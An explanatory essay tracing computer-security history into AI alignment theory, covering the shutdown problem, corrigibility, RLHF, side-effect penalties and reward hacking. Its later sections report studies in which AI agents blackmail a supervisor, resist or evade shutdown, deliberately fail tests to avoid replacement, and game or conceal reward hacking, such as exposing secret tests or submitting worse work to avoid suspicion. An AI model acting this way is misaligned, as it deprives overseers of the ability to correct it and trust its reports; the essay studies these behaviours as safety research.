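Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX line of computers, conceived its own A1 product, the VAX security kernel, in 1981. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine could run an ordinary operating system, and the kernel kept the machines apart. To guard against sabotage, Digital kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, off the company's network.

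A research prototype was working by 1984, but full testing by outside users didn't begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and its unfinished formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, although the outside tests had gone very well and its builders still believed it could earn an A1 rating.

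Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, and his colleagues described the reasons in accounts that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. The hardware was near the end of its life, and it was slower and more expensive than newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. As Lipner summed it up, Digital had a secure time-sharing system to sell "in a world that had largely moved to work stations". Digital had plans to fix these problems but wasn't convinced that sales would cover the cost.

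### Cheap computers and networks

The change in form removed much of the reason for multilevel systems. In a statement printed by Neumann, Lipner recalls that a major aim of these systems had been to avoid giving each user several computers. Once computers and network connections were cheap, an agency could give each user several, and its staff could avoid working under the awkward Bell-LaPadula rules. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a later NSA project, says that even the national security community couldn't resist cheap Windows workstations in the 1990s, despite repeated warnings about their security.

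Networks also changed the threats. According to Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. As late as 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT kept its C2 rating only on a machine with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled, and most people did not use it that way.

The security researcher Steven Bellovin, in another statement in Neumann's report, describes how badly the old rules fit a shopping website. Customers arrive from the public internet, so the server that answers them has to run as unclassified. But it also has to fetch their card numbers and hide each customer's number from all the others, so the site would need a separate compartment for each person on earth. Bellovin had already come to doubt the rules in 1988, when the Internet Worm, a self-spreading program, got into computers across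 the network. He reread the Orange Book and found nothing in it that would have stopped the worm. The Orange Book concentrated on a trusted kernel beneath untrusted programs, but most later attacks exploited the programs. If an attacker takes over a mail program, the kernel may correctly let the attacker do everything a mail program needs to do.

### Cost, delay and export rules

A rival explanation is that high-security products would have failed anyway. SCOMP received its A1 rating in 1985, sold fewer than thirty units and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3 rating. Government buyers wrote strong security requirements into their requests and then waived them. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies.

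The planners had also misjudged what people wanted. They expected businesses to adopt mandatory controls, but businesses don't classify documents as Secret or Top Secret, and banks worried more about someone altering a record than about someone reading it. Some military users had trouble too. The Naval Research Laboratory found a message system based on the Bell-LaPadula model almost unusable, because the model treats even an unclassified reply to a Secret message as a forbidden write to a lower classification level. These problems could arise on any kind of computer, which suggests that the move away from mainframes wasn't the only thing that went wrong.

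The effects of delay are harder to separate from the effects of betting on the wrong kind of computer. A five-year evaluation does limited harm if customers still want the same kind of machine when it ends. In the 1980s, an evaluation that long meant that a product was out of date when it arrived, and the next version had to be evaluated again. Walker complained that the centre made builders of verification tools convert them to run on Multics just as everyone else was moving to standalone machines.

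Digital might have found customers for its A1 kernel, at least in government, if the kernel had been free, quickly approved and legal to export. But Bellovin's objections would still have applied, since the kernel would have done little about flaws in the programs running on it. The C2 evaluations offer some evidence, because companies had their standard products evaluated and most major operating systems passed. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s, evaluated products were faring no better under attack than any others. But C2 required little proof of quality, so these results are weak evidence of how an A1 system would have done. Weak demand, cost and delay probably explain why the products failed. Even if they had succeeded, the change in the form of computing would have made them worth much less.

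Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, dispute that the old work had become irrelevant. They argue that developers wrongly decided that single-user computers needed less security, and that the internet then exposed the mistake. They also observe that shared computing was coming back, as companies began to run software and store data for many customers who had no reason to trust one another. Neither was a neutral judge, since Schell had launched much of the original research and Karger had worked on the VAX kernel, but they were right about the return of sharing, which cloud computing has since made common.

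### What later systems kept

The reference monitor transferred best. None of its three requirements involves clearances, terminals or the number of users, and they apply as well to a helicopter as to a mainframe. In an interview with Big Think, Kathleen Fisher described HACMS, a programme she managed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its engineers ran unverified software on top of a thin layer of verified code, after proving that this software could not disrupt the whole system. The approach protected a Boeing Little Bird helicopter from a team of hackers the programme invited to attack it.

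HACMS used a kernel called seL4, according to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The kernel is about the same size as SCOMP's, and the proof is of the kind that the Orange Book had postponed.

Mandatory access control survived with a different purpose. Android phones have enforced SELinux, a set of controls for the Linux operating system, throughout the system since 2014, mainly to confine programs rather than to protect Secret files. Lipner thought in 2015 that few people used SELinux or Oracle's Trusted Solaris outside national security, which understates SELinux's use. Windows stops a program with a low integrity level from altering system data at a higher level, the reverse of Bell-LaPadula's rule. Microsoft spent several releases adjusting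 this restriction because users who install software or change settings need exceptions, as the print program did.

Later systems have been less successful at meeting the requirement to stay small. Karger and Schell cite a rough estimate that SELinux with its example policy took up 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. That is more than two and a half times the size of the core of Multics in 1973.

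Virtual machines, the design Digital had chosen, became the normal way for cloud companies to isolate customers on a shared computer, and covert channels became a problem again. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, recover secrets from small timing differences on shared processors, using a principle that a researcher from the 1970s would have recognised.

Some of the most durable findings came from attacking Multics. In the early 1970s, Karger and Schell's team planted a harmless trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, in MIT's copy of the system. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The team also warned that a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, could insert trap doors into everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler. This threat applies to every form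 of computer, because people using any of them trust software that others have written.

The Common Criteria, an international evaluation system, replaced the Orange Book around 1999, and each participating country runs its own scheme under it. In 2014 the people running the American scheme, the successor to the NSA's centre, concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner counts mandatory security and its formal models among the "blind alleys" that consumed researchers' effort. That judgement seems too harsh, given the later uses of mandatory control.

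*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) covers what Digital's kernel taught about access control, layering, keeping the trusted part small, and verification. In a layered system, each part depends only on the parts below it. Lipner considers layering the project's biggest contribution, and Microsoft later restructured Windows in strict layers, which made new versions easier to build and test. But the VAX kernel's code and detailed design documents seem to have disappeared, so anyone who wants to reuse the engineering has to work from a handful of papers and some patents.

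## Alignment theory for a single goal-directed agent

Unlike the engineers who secured mainframes, the people who began working on AI alignment in the early 2000s had no powerful system to study and no good way to guess how one would work. They reasoned instead about an ideal agent and hoped their conclusions would hold for any sufficiently capable machine, however it was built. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 under another name. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed closely related arguments.

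### Expected utility and instrumental convergence

The ideal agent has a utility function, U, which gives each possible outcome a number. The higher the number, the higher the agent ranks the outcome. The agent also has beliefs: P(o | a) is the probability it assigns to outcome o if it takes action a. It scores each available action with the formula

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest score, or expected utility. For a delivery robot, U might be 10 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A short route that succeeds 70 per cent of the time scores 7 and a longer one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 9, so the robot takes the longer one.

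In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify what mechanism produces the choices. The early alignment theorists expected a powerful AI to come close to maximising expected utility, because inconsistent choices waste resources and a capable system would have reason to stop making them.

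Now suppose somebody may switch the robot off on the way. The parcel would then not arrive, so any action that makes a shutdown less likely raises the robot's expected score. The same would be true if U counted cured patients or proved theorems. Bostrom claimed more generally that some intermediate aims are useful to an agent for a wide range of final goals and situations. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, and their usual examples are staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals.

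Keeping one's goals is the least obvious case. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain that an agent that maximises U also uses U to judge any plan to change U. The change is nearly always a loss by that measure, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. It may also have a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it.

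*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds two gaps in this reasoning. First, an agent may have several goals, and staying switched on can serve one while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. Second, the argument is meant to support a claim about catastrophe, so it has to show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions are about to cause one. But a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including most that involve people. Whether the argument works therefore depends on which goals AI systems end up with, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't settle that.

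### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* examines whether anyone could design an agent without these incentives. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not deceive them, and keeps its safety measures working, including in any new agents it builds. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The agent gets the value of its task if the button isn't pressed, and a separate reward for shutting down if it is.

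That reward is hard to set. For example, an agent might have a task worth 10 points, with a 40 per cent chance that the programmers press the button before it finishes. If the reward for shutting down is c, the agent's expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × c if it leaves the button alone and c if it presses the button itself. Disabling the button loses 1 point, so the agent then scores 9 whatever c is.

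| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | **9** | 0 |
| 9 | **9.6** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | **20** |

An agent that cares only about its task disables its shutdown button. If it is rewarded generously for being shut down, it presses the button itself or, if it can't reach the button, may do something alarming so that the programmers will press it. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their general model.

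In this example, any reward between 7.5 and 10 makes the agent leave the button alone, but only because disabling it carries a penalty. As that penalty approaches zero, the range shrinks towards the single value 10. The right reward also changes over time. If the agent discovers that its task is now worth 30, a reward of 9 is far too low, because disabling the button scores 29 and leaving it alone scores only 21.6.

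Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. It adjusts the agent's reward so that shutting down is always worth exactly what the agent expects from continuing. The agent then has no incentive to cause or prevent a button press. In the version the paper analyses, however, it also has no incentive to keep the button working. For example, an agent writing control software for machinery on a building site won't accept even a tiny delay to include a stop command.

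Such an agent also plans as if nobody will press the button, which leads to odd gambles. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent, assuming no press, scores this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

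Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution, and philosophers have continued to work on the problem. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) turn one of the failures into a proposal by arguing for AI systems whose final goal is to be shut down. They think they can answer the objection that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not the tampering itself. Thorstad's counterexample is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether someone has asked, and an AI system's might too.

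### What the theory assumed about form

*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, removed a simplification from the standard model, which treats an agent like a video game player who sits outside the game's world and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is part of the world and much smaller than it, which makes even simple choices puzzling. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and can prove theorems about its own program. If it proves that it will take the $5, then in ordinary logic any statement beginning "if I take the $10" is true, including "if I take the $10, I get nothing". An agent that acts on such proofs can end up taking the $5.

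Demski and Garrabrant also asked how an agent can model a world too large for its memory, how it can trust successors more capable than itself, and how it can keep its own parts from pursuing other goals. Their work mostly describes problems, but it relaxed the assumption that an agent is a single coherent whole.

The earlier work depended on that assumption and on explicit goals. Utility indifference adds a term to a utility function, so it requires a utility function that programmers can edit. The theory also required someone to specify the right values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that a formal specification might fit human intentions poorly.

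MIRI's researchers didn't assume that programmers would write out an AI's values by hand. Soares discussed systems that learn values from labelled examples. The theory didn't require a particular architecture either. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to install their shutdown button, and thought it quite likely that a real solution would look nothing like their framework. They offered it as a simple model for studying incentives, so the absence of such a utility function in an LLM is a weak objection. Drexler later made a more basic criticism, that advanced AI need not be a single agent.

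### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

LLMs acquired their abilities in an order that early theorists had not anticipated. Pre-training on human text gave them a broad knowledge of what people value, and developers trained them to act only afterwards. The forum post *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* counts this as good luck, because developers can discuss a model's behaviour with it before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They can also train it on examples of good behaviour without defining it formally. A reply to the post points out the disadvantage that neural networks are unusually opaque and much harder to analyse than a hand-programmed AI would be.

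In 2023, this led to a dispute about whether MIRI had been wrong. Yudkowsky had written a parable in which someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie grants the wish in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

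Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should change MIRI's view of how hard alignment is. According to Barnett, MIRI had expected difficulty with an intermediate task, which was to build something people could consult to find out how good an outcome is. He quoted an earlier remark by Soares that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and it usually did what users meant. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

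Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger held that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about the right things. Their side argued that a system has to learn facts accurately to succeed at almost anything, but can predict the world well even with the wrong goal. It also argued that few of the goals a system could have would match human values, because those values are complex. Critics answered that developers choose what training penalises, so it can penalise bad behaviour as directly as false predictions.

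Barnett's supporters and critics also disagreed about how useful GPT-4's judgement would be. The critics argued that it is easy to write a program that asks GPT-4 what is good, but just as easy to write one that phones a stranger and asks, which few people would call a solution. The supporters replied that a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision, while an LLM can be part of the system that makes it.

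Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early. A year later, Barnett restated his argument more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people in AI safety expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue literally and to extremes, but that LLMs mostly don't behave like that.

Barnett seems right about this. The literal-minded genie was a prediction about the form advanced AI would take, and it describes LLMs badly. But GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions are weaker evidence about what happens when a powerful system searches for the outcome GPT-4 rates highest, because the search would tend to find outcomes that GPT-4 overrates. This older worry still applies to reinforcement learning, where models sometimes pursue the reward at the expense of the result their developers wanted.

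### Shutdown tests on LLM agents

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test whether AI agents resist shutdown. In one widely reported experiment, they gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Its behaviour may have depended on whether it believed the story. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test.

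Thorstad describes a simpler experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

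Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested the same situation but scored it more strictly, counting anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7 per cent of the time at first, and 84 per cent when the researchers instructed it in advance to accept a shutdown. Once they made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths and explained how to carry it out, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when they added that they would wipe it and install a newer model. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, but did not claim that the same wording would work everywhere.

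A commenter objected that instrumental convergence predicts this result. On the commenter's account, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and a firm instruction merely outweighs that reason. One of the investigators replied that the experiment showed only a narrow kind of convergence, tied to the task at hand, and gave no evidence that training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter had meant only this narrow kind, but expected smarter systems to apply the same reasoning more widely. The two agree about nearly all the facts, but their disagreement matters because developers can probably fix the narrow kind with clearer instructions, at least for now.

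*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to shutdown requests during ordinary software work. It inserted six different requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded sessions, for 63,000 tests in total. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the type of work. Some agents continued working even after confirming the signature, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished.

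On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, non-compliance was much more common without the signature check. The tests also included false shutdown requests hidden in files that the agents had to read, and the correct response was to ignore them.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
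| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage, so some of what looks like resistance may be reasonable caution. The 2015 model left this problem out because it included only the agent and its programmers, not outsiders who might send false requests.

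Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates in *SurvAIval*. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up computing power. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 per cent of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. The scenarios deliberately put the agents under pressure, and the definition of self-preservation is broad enough to include arguing before complying and handing the decision back to the person.

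The agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of these cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. Such explanations may be unreliable, so the researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a short test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. But agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted 54 per cent of the time when their memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes, and 10 per cent of the time when it did not. In another pair, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agents themselves.

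*Instrumental Choices* (2026), by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, measured how often agents break a rule when doing so would be useful, and found that they rarely did. Making the forbidden shortcut more necessary for the task affected how often they broke the rule more than raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence did. The paper found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

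The theory is right that agents sometimes resist shutdown because it would get in the way of something else they are trying to do. It is less useful for explaining why resistance rates differ so much between models. In *SurvAIval*, they ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Resistance doesn't simply rise with ability, at least in systems that developers have trained to accept correction.

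### Does the form matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the form advanced AI takes matters very little. In their view, training favours whatever internal mechanisms succeed. To succeed at long, difficult tasks, a system has to notice obstacles and find ways around them, and a system that does this reliably will behave as though it wants the result. An LLM is therefore one more route to the kind of agent the theory describes.

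Other defenders say that LLMs provide almost no evidence about such agents. They accept that an ordinary LLM may have no hidden planner, but they take this as a sign that it isn't yet generally intelligent, since humans, the only general intelligences we know, scheme and deceive. They argue that whatever prevents an LLM from doing the same also limits what it can achieve, so developers will try to remove it. Confidence in LLMs therefore depends on a form assumption too, because developers may go on believing that their systems are safe after changing the feature that made them so.

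That last warning is good, but the rest of the argument depends heavily on the comparison with humans. Humans also tend to care about one another, and someone who started from that fact would reach a different conclusion. To choose between the two conclusions, we would need to know which mechanisms humans and future AI systems share. The argument was also easier to make in 2023, when LLMs were poor agents. Now that LLMs carry out long tasks on their own, the argument's defenders need to say which important ability they still lack.

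The theory is also hard to test. A defender can count a model's resistance to shutdown as a confirmed prediction, but can also explain away its acceptance by saying that the model is too weak to matter or is hiding its intentions. The theorems in *Corrigibility* are conditional, so no experiment can refute them, but experiments can show whether trained systems meet their conditions, such as ranking outcomes consistently across situations. Defenders reply that the first clear test may come from a system too powerful to correct. This is a reason to take the theory seriously before there is clear evidence, but it gives researchers little help in deciding what to build or measure. For that, theorists would need to specify what signs to look for and at what level of ability.

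### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI changed course, but not because it decided it had studied the wrong kind of AI. In 2018, it announced new lines of research and said it would keep most of the results private. At the end of 2020, it reported that this work had largely fallen short of its hopes. In its January 2024 strategy statement, it put policy and public communication ahead of research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to agree to halt the development of more powerful systems. The team that worked on the theory of agents left MIRI that year.

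According to comments posted with *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, the funder Coefficient Giving approved up to $160 million to found an organisation called Resolution, which has hired an agent foundations team to continue MIRI-style research.

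## Safety research on reinforcement learning agents, 2016 to 2020

While MIRI studied ideal agents, researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind looked for safety problems they could test on existing learning systems. In 2016 the most impressive of these were reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent starts with random weights and no knowledge of the world, and learns to play a single game or control a single simulated body from reward alone.

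Several lines of safety research assumed that reinforcement learning agents would lead to more capable AI, and LLMs upset that assumption for all of them at about the same time. One line became a standard part of how companies build AI, another nearly disappeared, and a third seemed a curiosity for years before it became urgent. Comparing them is a rough natural experiment in what helps safety research survive a change in the form of advanced AI.

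### The cleaning robot and the gridworlds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a learning system might cause an accident and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the fastest route goes through it.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
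- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) aims to discuss accidents without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. It uses RL agents and supervised learning (training on labelled examples) to make the problems concrete, and predicts similar problems in other kinds of AI. It gives three reasons to expect the problems to grow: the promise of RL, more complex environments and more autonomy. The first chatbots built on LLMs had little autonomy and mostly produced text, so some of these problems looked less pressing for a few years.

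*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into tests on grids of at most ten squares by ten. Each grid has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In the side-effects grid, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A box blocks the direct path. If the agent pushes the box down into a corner, it reaches the goal in five steps with a reward of 45, but the box is then stuck there, so the hidden score is 10 lower, at 35. If the agent takes a longer route and pushes the box sideways, it reaches the goal in seven steps, and its reward and hidden score are both 43.

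In another grid, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. A safe agent should take the same route whether or not the supervisor is there. Leike and colleagues compared this problem to the diesel cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test.

The two standard agents that Leike and colleagues tested learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. This was expected, because neither agent could find out what the hidden scores measured. The tests were meant to give other researchers problems to solve. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, oversight and problems involving several agents because these were harder to express as grids. All three have since become large fields, so some effort probably went into problems that were convenient to express as grids instead of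 ones that mattered.

### Learning from human comparisons

It is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgments to train agents without a hand-written reward function.

The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts, and software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to score each moment so that the scores account for the person's choices, and the agent trains with those scores as its reward.

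The link between the numbers and the choices is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A. Only the difference between the clips matters. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predictor gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the person's choice, and if A scores 3 points more, about 95 per cent. Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as LLM pre-training, applied here to the probability the predictor gave to the person's actual choice.

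A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 human comparisons of short clips, made in less than an hour. On standard robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one game, the short clips may have confused the people judging them.

In one set of tests, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. The method failed because the agent later reached situations the predictor had never learned to score. In the game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

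The formula isn't specific to robots or games, so A and B can also be two paragraphs of text. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, an early LLM, but their summarising model mostly learned to copy sentences from the original. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, got much better summaries by working more closely with the people who compared them. Readers preferred these summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

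Moving to text required one important addition. An LLM already writes well before this training, and if it pursues the predicted reward too hard, it drifts into odd text that the predictor overrates. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained on

r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old is the probability that the original model gives the answer, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues found that with too weak a penalty, the predicted reward kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell.

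In 2022, OpenAI used this method, which researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way.

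RLHF arguably suits LLMs better than the agents it was made for, because pre-training has already taught an LLM to produce answers worth comparing. It is still limited by what people can judge. Most people can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but few can tell which of two long programs has a hidden flaw, and a model trained on their choices learns to produce whatever looks better to them. This is the oversight problem from the 2016 list. RLHF made oversight much more practical but did not solve the problem.

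### Penalties for side effects

A designer can subtract points when an agent breaks a particular vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Researchers studying such penalties, called impact measures, soon had difficulty defining what should count as a change.

If the penalty measures the distance from the starting state, the agent will try to stop every change, including those made by other people. It is better to measure the distance from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also have effects, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Leike and colleagues added that an agent might finish its task and then undo the benefit. For example, a robot that has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt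 might put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Any measure of distance also depends on how the designer describes the world, so a spinning fan may count as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, avoids measuring distance between states. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never has to pursue. For each of them, Q_i(s, a) is the best total the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

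R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and reaching a far door. If it does nothing, it could score 6 on the first and 4 on the second.

| Action | Task reward | Vase goal | Door goal | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |
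| Go through the vase | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.7 |

With λ = 1, breaking the vase still scores higher than going round it, 9.3 to 8.9. With λ = 5, going round it scores higher, 8.5 to 6.5. With λ = 100, both routes score below zero, so the robot stays where it is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so getting closer to the door also lowers the robot's score. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage an agent from collecting power that its task doesn't require.

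One of the auxiliary goals in this example happens to involve the vase, but the designer may not need to know which goals will be relevant. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made agents in gridworlds cautious and effective. This is probably because irreversible damage reduces the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, and a random selection will usually include some of them.

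In 2020, Turner and colleagues got good results in SafeLife, a larger simulated world, with a side-effect penalty based on a single random auxiliary reward. Research on these penalties then slowed, and no leading developer is known to have trained an LLM with one. A chatbot's conversation has no obvious equivalent of a vase that an agent might break or a box it might move. Any harm comes from what readers do with the answer. The penalty also compares each action with doing nothing, and it isn't clear whether that would mean a refusal, an empty reply or a bland one.

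The idea has recently reappeared in a looser form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. In methods of this kind, an operator aiming for a 5 per cent rate might raise λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lower it by 0.05 after each acceptable one. These changes balance when 5 per cent of outcomes are bad. The operator does not have to guess λ in advance, but somebody has to notice the bad outcomes, and even a low average rate could include a catastrophe.

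### Reward hacking, from a boat race to software

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by OpenAI in December 2016, describes the best-known early case of reward hacking. The agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. It circled in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and although it caught fire and hit other boats, it scored higher than people usually did. The designers could easily have fixed this by rewarding finishing.

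Reward hacking became far more serious when companies began training LLMs by RL on programming and other long tasks, with automatic checks supplying the reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current systems routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data, and play down problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that the evaluator METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests. It also cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

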